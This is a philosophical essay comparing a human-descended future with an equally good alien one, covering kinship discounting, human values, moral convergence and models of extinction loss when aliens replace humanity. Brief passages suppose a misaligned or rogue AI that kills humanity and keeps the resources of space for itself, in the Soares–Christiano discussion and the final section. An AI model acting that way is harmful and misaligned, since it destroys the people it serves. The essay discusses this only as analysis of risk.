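Most people feel closer to their children than to their grandchildren, and hardly anyone feels close to a descendant who will live in the year 4000. How quickly such ties may fade has become a practical question in the economics of climate change. Economists often give future welfare less weight merely because it is in the future, at a yearly rate called pure time preference. William Nordhaus has used a rate of 1.5%, which makes welfare in 500 years count for about 1/1,710 as much as the same amount today, and welfare in 1,000 years about one three-millionth as much.

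Most moral philosophers think it is indefensible to discount the welfare of future people, since people don't matter less for being born later. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, asks whether kinship could still justify some discounting. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and our special reasons to care about them weaken at each step.

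Discounting for kinship would affect the choice between a human and an alien future, but discounting for time alone would not, because the humans and the aliens would live at the same dates. Mogensen agrees with Derek Parfit that kinship only adds to the concern we owe everybody. As this extra concern shrinks, a descendant's weight falls towards a stranger's but never below it. Mogensen thinks that valuing one of us above 1,710 living strangers would be excessive clan loyalty, so he rejects any discounting that values one of us above that many descendants. He suggests that their weight should never fall below about 1/500 of our own.

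Suppose, for illustration, that the chooser gives a stranger's interests a weight of 1 and their own child's interests an extra weight of 500, which halves with each generation of 25 years. The last column of the table assumes that all the humans belong to the generation in that row and have 10 units of welfare each. It shows the welfare per alien life above which the chooser would switch to the aliens.

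| Generation | Years from now | Extra weight | Chooser switches above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 500 | 5,010 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.98 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.00095 | 10.0095 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.0000000009 | 10.000000009 |

By the time the two futures diverge, the extra weight that kinship gives our descendants can do little more than break an exact tie. After a million generations, it would be too small to matter to anybody. Slower fading would delay this, but if the extra weight keeps shrinking towards zero, it still makes little difference to a future that lasts long enough.

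In the table, the chooser is one ancestor among billions. Mogensen argues that people can also have reasons of partiality together that none of them has alone. In his example, Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, along with a stranger called Zoya. The two mothers can save exactly two of the three, and only if they cooperate. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. Similarly, everyone alive now might have a joint reason to favour future humans, all of whom will be descended from some of us.

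Loyalty might fade much more slowly across generations if present humanity holds it as a group. My share in the ancestry of someone forty generations from now is tiny, but present humanity's share is complete, because she has no other ancestors alive today. Mogensen still thinks that later generations are more and more distantly related to us, even as a group. He also asks us to imagine discovering human beings on other planets. They would be strangers to the whole world community, and it is only an accident that no such people exist. We shouldn't favour ourselves over our remote descendants more than we would favour ourselves over these strangers. That protects our descendants from neglect, but it gives us no reason to favour them over the strangers, or over the aliens in the test case, who are strangers too.

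Loyalty may still fade if it is based on something other than kinship. *Eigenism* (2026) bases concern for the future on how far that future continues our own pattern rather than on biological descent, and it also concludes that the connection weakens over time, because every step of transmission loses information.

### Descendants as strange as the aliens

Suppose that after a million years, our descendants have no more in common with us than the aliens do. They have no faces, we couldn't learn their language, and they have never heard of Earth. They differ from the aliens only in being descended from us.

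Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that humanity could survive very large changes if the changes were gradual. They compare humanity with a person, using an account of personal identity that Parfit discusses. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was eight, but on this account she is the same person if an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and desires connects her to that child. Likewise, humanity could change completely over a million years and still be humanity, as long as each stage was closely connected to the next. Partiality towards humanity would then give us reason to resist sudden transformations, but not slow ones.

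The comparison may explain why the faceless people would still belong to our lineage, but not why we should prefer them. An unbroken chain of parents and children also connects us with chimpanzees, through ancestors who lived several million years ago. Every link is as close as that between a mother and her baby, but people don't feel they owe a chimpanzee the loyalty they owe a sister.

Wallace suggests another reason why change might weaken the tie. Nearly everything we find meaningful, from sport to the arts, depends partly on our biological limits. If our descendants removed those limits, their activities might not seem valuable to us in the way ours do.

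Our concern may weaken even when biology hasn't changed. Crocker imagines that aliens kidnap the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raise their children without any knowledge of human culture. Generations later, the captives' DNA would still be like ours. Crocker thinks that we should wish them well and might still love them as fellow humans, but that Scheffler's other reasons to care about them would be gone. The faceless people have lost both human culture and their resemblance to us. Anyone who still prefers them to the aliens has the same desire as the sperm donor, extended over 40,000 generations.

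### Preferring a future and thinking it better

A person can want humanity to continue without basing that wish on a moral principle. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) held that only the welfare of people who exist or will exist counts morally. He still very much wanted humanity to have a long future. In a passage that Crocker quotes from Scheffler's book, he called this a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" and said it would be a pity if what he saw as a great adventure stopped.

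This appeal to loyalty is easy to defend because it is so modest. A woman who wants a child of her own, when her neighbours could have an equally happy one, need not believe that the world would be better with hers in it. Her reason is that the child would be *hers*. If we leave her out of the description, each outcome contains one happy child, and neither is better. Someone who chooses a human future over an equally good alien one likewise does so because its people would be descended from *us*. Her attachment to them, however strong, can't show that human ancestry makes a future better.

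A person can even prefer a future that they consider worse. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest that, up to a point, we might be permitted to save humanity instead of an alien civilization that was objectively *more* valuable. They also cite Robert Adams, who thought that we could legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species. Both claims would be incoherent if preferring a future meant judging it better.

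*Attachment and Axiology*, a chapter of *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, contrasts Scheffler's approach with population axiology, which tries to rank outcomes that contain different people. In *The Afterlife*, he finds it implausible that human existence has so much impersonal value that any outcome in which it continues is better than any in which it doesn't. Greaves thinks that Scheffler exaggerates the difference between his approach and population axiology, and that population axiology can explain very well why future generations matter. But if we rank the two futures in the test case by the welfare they contain, they are equal.

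The best argument that the human-descended future is better relies on Cohen's pyramid rather than his "they are us". If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick has also suggested, then perhaps everyone, even a visiting alien, has reason to want it to continue rather than give way to something equally good. But this argument doesn't depend on loyalty, and it won't always favour us. If the aliens had lived in the region for a million years, and a human civilization could arise there only if they died out, the same argument would imply that the alien future was better.

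## Preferring human values rather than the human species

Many people hope for a human future because of what they expect it to contain, not out of loyalty to the species. They say they care, for instance, whether the people in it are honest, look after their sick and let one another disagree. They expect humans to go on caring about such things, and they would be just as glad to leave the galaxy to aliens who cared about the same things.

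Stories about aliens rarely separate a preference for human values from loyalty to the human species, because the humans in them usually share our ideals and the invaders don't. To tell the two reasons apart, we have to vary origin and values independently. The table does this for a loyalist, who cares only whether the future's inhabitants descend from us, and an idealist, who cares only what they value.

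| | Values we would endorse | Values we would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human descendants | Loyalist: joint first. Idealist: joint first. | Loyalist: joint first. Idealist: joint last. |
| Aliens | Loyalist: joint last. Idealist: joint first. | Loyalist: joint last. Idealist: joint last. |

As an example of values we would reject, imagine a society that prizes obedience above everything. Its members are born into castes, their rulers lie to them about their history, and a drug keeps them so content that each life still contains 10 units of welfare. A strict impartialist who counts only welfare ranks all four futures equally.

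The loyalist and the idealist both prefer humans who share our ideals to aliens who don't. They disagree when the honest, tolerant civilization is alien and the caste society is human. The pure loyalist must then choose the caste society, which is hard to accept. She might answer that a mother doesn't give up her son because he has turned out badly. But the son already exists, unlike the future humans. Someone choosing between the two futures is more like a furniture maker deciding who should inherit her workshop. If she leaves it to a nephew who will sell the tools rather than to an apprentice who loves the work, we would conclude that she cared more about family than about furniture.

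Most people are probably attached to both human values and the human species to some degree. If loyalty to the species is as weak as its defenders say, the choice between the tolerant aliens and the human caste society should depend on their values, and loyalty should matter only when two civilizations have about equally good values.

It isn't always obvious which values we would reject. A Roman senator shown modern Italy might conclude that his descendants had abandoned everything decent, because they had given up slavery, gladiators and the household gods. Yudkowsky's *Cosmopolitan value* (2017) therefore appeals to what we would come to value if we knew more, thought longer and understood ourselves better. An alien civilization that seemed bizarre at first might then turn out to be "a galaxy no less to be valued than our own". By that standard, the left-hand column includes descendants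 who have given up our ideals for good reasons and aliens whose way of life we would admire once we understood it.

### Soares's comparison

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to work out how much an idealist should expect to lose if aliens inherit the future. He imagined humanity and a randomly chosen alien species each shaping our part of the universe with the help of aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than its makers and does what they would ideally want. For comparison, he also considered humans who never build superintelligence and humans who build one but fail to align it.

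Soares sorted the results into seven categories that he developed with his colleague Rob Bensinger. The last column below shows his odds for each category, converted to percentages, if humans never build superintelligence and no aliens overpower them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value is realised | 14% |
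| Weak utopia | More is lost, but the result is at least as good as glorious human civilizations in which far fewer bad things happen for no reason | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling the available space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
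| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | close to 0% |

He thought humans with aligned superintelligence would do best, followed by humans without it, then aliens with superintelligence, and finally the misaligned AI, with a large drop in value at each step. He guessed that the futures of humans without superintelligence and aliens with it differed in value by orders of magnitude. Still, he expected most alien futures to be "pretty good" or "meh", and on the whole much better than an empty universe. He put the probability of a strong dystopia close to 0% in every scenario.

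Soares warned that his probabilities were "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". He did not derive them from a model, and he gave them only because words like "unlikely" would have been even less informative. His ranking is more informative than the figures, and his reasons for the ranking are the most informative part.

One reason Soares favours humans is that he doubts most advanced aliens are conscious. He put the odds that many such species are sentient at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3, assuming his picture of consciousness isn't hugely mistaken, and he thought there was about a one in four chance that it is. The test case removes this part of the advantage he gives humans, because it stipulates that the aliens flourish, and a being that feels nothing presumably doesn't have a life worth 10 units to it.

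That leaves his expectation that aliens will want different things. Yet he isn't a loyalist. He thinks it would be better for humanity to meet aliens than to be alone, even though our descendants would then control less of the universe, and he would want us to treat the aliens kindly even if they weren't kind to us. But if our region were three times the size of theirs, he thinks we shouldn't hand over a third of our stars just to make the shares equal, because in most cases the aliens would do less good with them.

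### Whether kindness comes by default

People often ask Soares why AI should have human values rather than its own. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he replies that he wants AI to share our broader wishes rather than his taste for vanilla ice cream. Those wishes include the wish that alien minds get whatever satisfies them. But other minds won't necessarily share this wish just because it includes them. We may hope that an alien ant-queen gets what she wants, and she may feel no such goodwill towards us. Soares sees the dream of universal goodwill as a product of human values, not a feature of the universe.

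His explanation of how humans came to care about strangers makes it sound rather accidental. Our ancestors needed help from people outside their families, they weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour was worth, and they changed too fast for natural selection to reduce the resulting generosity. A species that lived only among close kin, or tracked favours perfectly, might never have developed this concern for strangers.

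Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that humans do care a little about what even powerless creatures want, and that a list of accidents in our history doesn't show that other histories rarely lead to the same result. Soares restated the objection in numbers. Kindness arose in the only case we know, so we might start by giving it a 50% chance of arising in another. Arguments about accidents might reduce that to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%. This seems a fair reason to avoid extreme confidence, although a single case is weak evidence, and even weaker if a species that cared only for its own would never have raised the question.

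Soares and Christiano were mainly arguing about whether a powerful AI would spare humans. The choice between two futures depends more on how the aliens would treat one another. Aliens could be devoted friends and parents but have no sympathy for any other species. They would be terrible neighbours, yet a trillion of them might live very well if they had the region to themselves. Their lack of universal goodwill would still be a defect by our standards, and a serious one if they kept animals or built conscious machines, but it needn't make their own lives worse than ours.

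### Whether aliens would reach the same morality

An idealist has less reason to worry about aliens if moral truths are there for anyone to discover, as mathematical truths seem to be. Mulgan's *The ethics of ET* contrasts two views of morality. On the first, moral facts don't depend on any mind or species, and any sufficiently sophisticated being would recognise them and want to act on them. On the second, morality comes from the nature that humans happened to evolve, so aliens with a different nature would have a different morality.

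But even if everyone finds the moral truth, we may not like it. Mulgan suggests that universal moral facts could explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. If life is common, a single expanding species should have left visible traces, so perhaps every species that could expand decides not to. That would require a reason that persuades every advanced mind. It might be a duty to leave the universe alone, or even the conviction that nothing is worth doing. It can't be a duty to create as many happy beings as possible, because that would fill the galaxy with activity. Mulgan calls his conclusions very speculative, but they matter to an idealist because, if he is right, wise humans would share the values of wise aliens rather than ours.

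Moral truth might also fail to produce agreement. *Moral realism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that objective moral facts suggest convergence but don't strictly imply it, since something must cause minds to find them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that even if people found the correct morality, it might strike most of them as weird, and they could accept it without acting on it, as many of us do when we admit that we should give more to charity. If moral beliefs did always motivate people, some would avoid learning the truth.

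Aliens might instead come to resemble us because they face the same problems. In *The convergent path to the stars*, Maxime Riché describes a series of contests that decide who gets to settle space, first between kinds of biochemistry, then between planets, species, regions, states, companies and finally individuals. He thinks the winners everywhere will tend to share certain traits. Any civilization that builds starships must deal with members who use public goods without contributing to them and with agents who cheat those they work for, and norms of fairness, honesty and accountability help with both.

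These pressures seem real, but they better explain how people cooperate than what goals they cooperate to achieve. The Romans kept contracts and built aqueducts, and they also filled stadiums to watch men die. A space-faring species would have to cooperate at least as well as the Romans did, but it could use that cooperation to run the caste society.

Riché also makes an argument from ignorance in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He points out that we can't predict what humanity will do with the far future, let alone what aliens will do. Unless we find that humanity is quite unusual, we should therefore expect humanity and aliens to produce similar value. He calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. He presents only the case for similarity and leaves the counterarguments for other work.

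One counterargument is that we aren't entirely ignorant. We know humans are special in one respect, because we are judging both civilizations by standards that humans hold. If a stranger picked a novel for you at random, you would expect to like it less than one your sister picked, even if you knew nothing about either book. This reply works only if standards vary between species, because if every civilization eventually discovers the same ones, being judged by human standards gives humans no advantage.

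### Betting on contingency

Most people are unsure whether morality is discoverable or contingent, and they might think this uncertainty favours humans. The two civilizations do equally well if morality is discoverable, but humans are more likely to share our values if it is contingent. Since humans do at least as well in both cases, even a small chance that morality is contingent is enough to favour them.

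Suppose the chooser thinks there is an 80% chance that moral truth is discoverable, and that either civilization would then have a 60% chance of finding it and living by it. In the other 20% of cases, values are contingent, and she thinks human descendants have a 50% chance of having values she would endorse, while aliens have a 10% chance. The first row of the table shows the overall chance of a future with good values, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

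| Assumption | Human descendants | Aliens |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58% | 50% |
| Aliens have a 70% chance of finding and following moral truth | 58% | 58% |
| Human values drift, so the 50% chance falls to 15% | 51% | 50% |

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on "all else equal". The second row shows that a modest advantage for aliens in discovering moral truth would cancel the whole benefit. We have no particular reason to think aliens are better or worse at ethics than we are, so perhaps the chooser may ignore this possibility. She can't ignore drift so easily, because we have seen it happen.

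Forethought gives several reasons to expect more disagreement about values among humans. Humans have done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as people who walk in different directions from the same place are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Some of their present agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who can redesign their own minds, with AI advisers of their choosing, may diverge much faster. Finally, we judge history by the values it arrived at, so it naturally seems to us to have been moving towards better ones.

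If human and alien values both drift at random, the fact that humans start closer to our present values matters less over time. Suppose each civilization's values move one step in a random direction every century, and the aliens start 10 steps away from us. After *n* centuries, the typical distance from our present values (the root mean square) is √*n* steps for humans and √(*n* + 100) for aliens. After a hundred centuries, that is 10 steps for humans and about 14 for aliens. After a million, it is 1,000 for humans and 1,000.05 for aliens. Humans typically remain closer, but the difference eventually stops mattering, much as kinship does over many generations.

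Human values do not change entirely at random. Parents love their children in very different cultures, and people who change their minds after an argument often end up with views they would have respected beforehand. It is therefore reasonable to bet on humans for the next few thousand years, and for longer if reflection keeps our descendants near ideals that we would endorse. Fixing today's values permanently might stop the drift, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them, just as fixing Roman values would have preserved slavery.

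### Whether "by our lights" is partiality

If values are contingent, an alien idealist should expect other aliens to share hers, so she should bet on them by the same reasoning. When humans and aliens each back the side more likely to agree with them, their preference begins to look like loyalty again, based on shared values instead of shared ancestry.

Soares denies that preferring human values is a bias towards the human species. Like Williams, he thinks that our standards come from human brains and not from the universe. But like Kahane, he thinks that such standards can still give aliens full weight, just as a citizen of one country can sincerely oppose nationalism. Relying on our own standards doesn't make us biased, just as a juror isn't biased because she relies on her own judgement of the evidence, since she has no one else's to rely on.

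Whether someone is being partial depends on whether it matters to her that the values are hers. A woman who hates cruelty doesn't think it would be fine if she had grown up enjoying it. If she learned that someone was going to brainwash her into enjoying it, she would want her future self stopped from being cruel. By contrast, if she learned that she would prefer chocolate ice cream next year, she would simply order chocolate then. So when she rejects a cruel alien future, she isn't favouring her own side, though she may be wrong about what is good.

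Suppose a Welsh speaker hopes that people will still speak Welsh in a thousand years. She is attached to Welsh because it is her own language, and she would have cherished Breton just as much if she had been born in Brittany. This is partiality towards a language rather than a people, so aliens who learned Welsh could satisfy it. Some of what people call human values is partiality of this kind. People want the future to contain cathedrals, cricket and jokes about mothers-in-law, not just other things that are equally good.

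Soares's own standard includes a trace of loyalty. He calls an outcome better if it is better by cosmopolitan values that also give a fair share to human styles of fun. If the reason for that share is fairness, alien styles deserve one too, and the two claims cancel out when only one civilization will exist. If the reason is that human styles are ours, he is giving some weight to loyalty.

In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a self-described human-centric chauvinist asked Soares why our selfish desires should matter any less than our broad and inclusive ones. If both are just facts about human brains, Soares can't claim that anything outside us makes the inclusive ones better. He can say that people who reflect often want their sympathies to overrule their prejudices, but he couldn't point to any mistake made by someone who reflects and feels otherwise.

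Another comment on the post describes a view it attributes to people like the economist Robin Hanson, that we shouldn't make huge sacrifices so that human values prevail over those of AI. We have benefited from changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have prevented. That is a good reason to be modest about our present ideals, but some changes are still worse than others. We can be glad that our ancestors failed to preserve slavery and still try to stop our descendants from bringing it back.

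### Equal by whose measure

The test case assigns 10 units of welfare to every life, but people disagree about what welfare is. According to Forethought, theories of welfare that support much the same goals today, such as better health, will support very different kinds of life once technology can provide almost anything. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied desires would see little point in it. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters may disagree about which possible experiences are best.

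We can't show that two futures are equally good by judging each civilization by its own standard. Aliens who wanted only to turn galaxies into paperclips would then flourish whenever they had enough paperclips, and an idealist would rightly deny that their future was as good as ours. If we judge both futures by our standard, the idealist can accept that they are equal, but only because the aliens meet a human test. If there is a correct standard, we should use it, and we would have to say the futures are "equal by the correct measure, whatever it is".

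Another option is to make the two futures equal on everything that any plausible theory counts as valuable. Suppose that only pleasure and friendship count, and that a human life scores 10 on each, while an alien life scores 14 for pleasure and 6 for friendship. If the two count equally, both lives average 10. If pleasure counts three times as much as friendship, the alien life averages 12, and if friendship counts three times as much as pleasure, it averages 8. The two lives are therefore equal only if pleasure and friendship have equal weight. But if the alien life also scores 10 on both, it equals the human life whatever the weights are.

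This strict version doesn't require us to decide which theory is correct, although we still have to decide, as human beings, which theories are plausible and how to compare one mind's pleasure with another's. The drawback is that the aliens become less alien, since they must have as much friendship as we do and not some unfamiliar good in its place. An idealist who accepts this version and cares about values because they make a future good has no reason left to prefer humans. If she still prefers them, she is attached either to the people or to the particular culture that produced her ideals.

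## What human extinction would cost if aliens took our place

We will never face the choice in the test case, but some of our decisions affect how likely humanity is to die out. How bad extinction would be depends partly on who else would use the space our descendants would have settled.

Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity
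- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors, since that difference includes nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might flourish for a billion years, but the war that kills everyone would prevent that. Longtermists often give the same reason for prioritising the prevention of extinction.

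### If someone else would fill the space

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that this reasoning assumes the universe would stay empty without us. He imagines a graduate student who points a space telescope at a planet of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and sees city lights on its night side. If our nearest neighbour has a civilization, our galaxy probably contains billions of them. If we destroyed ourselves, another civilization would then settle the space we would have settled, and if we survived, most of the space we settled would be lost to someone else. The difference between the two wars would shrink, and the deaths of the first 99% would again be most of the harm.

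The argument assumes that future lives matter as much as present ones and that alien lives matter too. It also assumes that the aliens would reach the space we would have used and do about as much good there. Tabarrok thinks we would have no grounds for expecting humans to be far from average. Microbes on a nearby planet would be less dramatic evidence than city lights, but they would also support the argument by suggesting that life starts easily. Even without aliens, another species on Earth might take our place. If octopuses needed ten million years to do it, the delay would hardly matter on the timescales longtermists consider.

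Tabarrok concludes that the prospect of alien replacement weakens the case for Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, even if that means giving up some chance of a wonderful future. Suppose that caution guarantees humanity a future worth V, while a new technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of producing a future worth 1.8V. If no aliens would replace us, the gamble is worth 0.9V on average, so we should be cautious. But if aliens would replace 70% of V after our extinction, the gamble is worth 1.25V, which is more than caution offers. This calculation leaves out the eight billion people who might die, and anyone who believes in rights can refuse the gamble on their behalf even if aliens would later settle the galaxy.

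The main objection to Tabarrok is that the future is so large that even a small part of it outweighs the present. In the test case, V is 10 trillion units. If each death today is a loss of 10 units, the war that kills 99% of us causes a loss of about 79 billion. Killing the last 1% adds less than a billion, plus whatever part of V the aliens don't replace. If they replace 70%, the unreplaced part is 3 trillion units, or about 38 times the loss from the war. Parfit's ranking of the two differences reverses only if the aliens replace more than 99.2% of V.

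Tabarrok's argument is therefore a weak reply to Parfit, but it may still affect how much effort we should put into survival rather than other ways of improving the far future.

### A model of the loss

If humanity dies out, aliens settle a share *s* of the space our descendants would have used. Let *q* be the value they create there, relative to what humans would have created in the same space. They replace *sq*V, so an impartial person counts the loss from extinction as

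V − *sq*V = V(1 − *sq*).

A partial person multiplies the value of human-descended lives by *w*, so she counts the loss as V(*w* − *sq*). If *s* is 0.7, *q* is 1 and *w* is 1.2, the loss from extinction is 0.3V for an impartial person and 0.5V for the partial one. Neither figure includes the deaths of people alive today. Each row of the table after the first changes one of these values.

| Assumption | Impartial loss | Partial loss |
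|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.7, *q* = 1, *w* = 1.2 | 0.3V | 0.5V |
| No aliens come (*s* = 0) | V | 1.2V |
| Aliens settle all of the space (*s* = 1) | 0 | 0.2V |
| Aliens do half as much good as we would (*q* = 0.5) | 0.65V | 0.85V |
| Aliens do 50% more good (*q* = 1.5) | −0.05V | 0.15V |
| Aliens do as much harm as we would do good (*q* = −1) | 1.7V | 1.9V |
| Weaker loyalty (*w* = 1.05) | 0.3V | 0.35V |
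| Stronger loyalty (*w* = 1.5) | 0.3V | 0.8V |

The quality of the aliens' future, *q*, can matter most, because it has no fixed limits and may be negative. The reasons for putting it above or below 1 are the same as in the comparison of human and alien values. But *q* matters only in proportion to *s*, so it makes no difference if no aliens ever come.

Loyalty adds 0.2V to the loss whatever the aliens do. In an empty universe, that raises the loss by only a fifth, and everyone already agrees that extinction would be a catastrophe in that case. With *s* at 0.7 and *q* at 1, it raises the loss by two thirds. If the aliens would replace us completely, as in the test case, loyalty accounts for the entire loss. Loyalty also raises how good the aliens must be before someone regards our extinction as no loss, leaving aside the people it kills. When *s* is 0.7, the threshold for *q* is about 1.43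 for the impartial person and about 1.71 for the partial person.

Loyalty has less effect on the choice between projects. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. One project would raise that chance by one percentage point, and a second would make the human future 1.25% better if we survive. In an empty universe, each is worth 0.01V. If aliens would replace 70% of V, the survival project is worth only 0.003V to an impartial person, but the second project keeps its full value because it takes no space from anyone. The partial person values the two projects at 0.005V and 0.012V. The survival project is therefore worth 30% as much as the second to the impartial person and 42% as much to the partial one, so both should prefer the second. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché suggests a shift of this kind, from preventing extinction towards ensuring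 that humanity has good values if it settles space.

### How much of our space aliens would settle

No one has observed an alien civilization, so estimates of *s* come from models. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why we exist so early in the history of the universe. They assume that evolution must complete several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a civilization. If there are *n* such steps, a planet's chance of completing them within time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance. Since many small stars will burn far longer than the Sun, we would expect nearly all civilizations to arise long after ours.

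Their explanation is that any civilization that evolves independently must do so before others fill the universe. Some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand at great speed, visibly change the space they take and prevent others from arising there. We don't see them because they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The 40–50% isn't an estimate of *s*, because it counts space that others hold now, not space that we would otherwise reach first. But if such civilizations will eventually fill almost everything, *s* should be close to 1.

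Tristan Cook couldn't reproduce this result in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Using Hanson and colleagues' kind of reasoning, Cook found about an 85% chance that no aliens will compete with us for the part of the universe we can affect. But if we were certain that planets around long-lived red dwarf stars can support advanced life, the same reasoning would favour a crowded future.

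Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that biologists and astronomers have also challenged the idea of hard steps. Kipping's own model doesn't assume them. In it, self-copying probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half of the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had launched them. For probes close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. So *s* could be high even if hardly any civilization chooses to expand. But the model doesn't cover whether the probes would create anything worthwhile, and if they only copied themselves, *q* would be zero.

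### What our own existence tells us

The larger disagreement is about whether our existence is evidence that civilizations are common. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist, so a theory that implies a thousand times as many as another gets a thousand times the weight. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so a theory gains no weight merely by implying that there are more of them.

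Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, estimates how common expanding civilizations are by combining the self-indication assumption with the fact that no aliens have reached us. If civilizations can travel between galaxies at 80% of the speed of light, those from about 17 quadrillion planets could have arrived by now. None has, so expanding civilizations must be rare, but the self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which they are as common as their absence here allows. Finnveden's median estimate is about one expanding civilization for every 26 quadrillion planets. At that rate, we would expect about 0.7 of them to have reached us already, so their absence is not very surprising.

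Finnveden then simulated how civilizations would spread, assuming that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. On average, humanity's descendants were the first to reach only 5% of the space within their range. Without them, aliens would have taken 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. The 64% is an estimate of *s*, which ranged from about 50% to 80% as Finnveden varied the assumptions. Travel speed has little effect on the estimate because, if aliens travel faster, the fact that they haven't reached us yet implies that they are rarer. In the discussion below the post, Finnveden gave a wider range of 30–95%.

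With *s* at 0.64, preventing extinction is worth 36% as much as it would be in an empty universe if aliens do as well as we would, and about 70% as much if they do half as well. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, it is worth 164% as much. In the later *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden calls the effect on priorities minor. Finnveden expects that even a policy of cooperating with distant aliens would not lead us to weigh a random civilization's values more than half as heavily as our own.

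Others reject the claim that aliens are common. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of evidence for aliens seems paradoxical only if we are overconfident about how often life arises. After accounting for the uncertainty in published estimates, they found a large probability that there is little or no alien life.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give a more direct reason not to infer a crowded universe from our existence. In a universe of N people, each with a tiny chance ε of having exactly the memories and circumstances of a woman called Alice, the chance that Alice exists is about Nε. But Brewer and colleagues think she should also treat herself as a random pick from everyone who exists, and the chance of picking her is 1/N. Multiplying the two chances cancels N and leaves ε, so her existence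 is no evidence that the population is large.

If they are right, the case for a high *s* loses much of its support, but not necessarily all of it. Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, shows how much depends on decision theory instead. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us, who face the same decisions and make the same choices. Causal decision theory counts only what our own actions cause, while evidential decision theory also counts what our choice indicates about our copies' choices. More of these copies exist if civilizations are common, so under evidential decision theory crowded universes count for more in our decisions, even if we think them no more probable.

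A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an empty universe and a crowded one are equally likely. In the empty one, the human future is worth 100, and no aliens would replace us. In the crowded one, it is worth only 5, because neighbours limit our expansion, and aliens would settle 90% of our space if we died out. We have far more to lose in the empty universe, so *s* should be weighted by what is at stake. Aliens would then recover only about 4% of our future, compared with a simple average of 45%. With the same assumptions about aliens, the weighted figure rises to 88% if the crowded universe contains a thousand times as many of our copies and we count all of their choices.

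Riché's estimates show a similar contrast. On causal reasoning, other civilizations would recover at most about 1% of our resources given Finnveden's view of how common life is, and at most 50% given Cook's. On evidential reasoning, the figures are 64% and 84%. The 64% is Finnveden's result, so it isn't independent confirmation, and Riché obtained the 84% by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. Neither number is very reliable as a forecast. The gap between causal and evidential reasoning is more informative, because better astronomical observations alone won't close it.

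Riché also points out that the Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, long enough for another species to build a civilization. That would raise the share of our space that someone else recovers, even on causal reasoning. But aliens might arrive billions of years after we would have, and stars would burn out in the meantime. Riché guesses that this delay would waste about 6% of the resources, which lowers the 84% estimate to 79%.

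Someone who reasons causally and expects few aliens should therefore treat extinction as the loss of nearly all of V. Someone who counts the choices of copies, or who accepts the self-indication assumption, should take replacement by aliens seriously. How good the aliens would be and how loyal we are to humanity make much difference only in this second case.

### Why an expanding AI differs from an asteroid

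An asteroid that killed everyone would leave our part of space open to others, but an AI that did so might use that space itself. The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues that a rogue AI would probably try to keep the resources around it, whereas a disaster caused by biotechnology would leave them for aliens.

If the AI creates nothing of value and keeps aliens out, nothing replaces the value of our future. The loss is V for an impartial person and *w*V for a partial one, however many aliens there are. With the starting values of 0.7, 1 and 1.2, the impartial person loses V to the AI but only 0.3V to the asteroid, so the AI is more than three times as bad. The partial person loses 1.2V to the AI and 0.5V to the asteroid, so the AI is 2.4 times as bad. The ratio is lower for her because she minds the end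 of humanity for its own sake.

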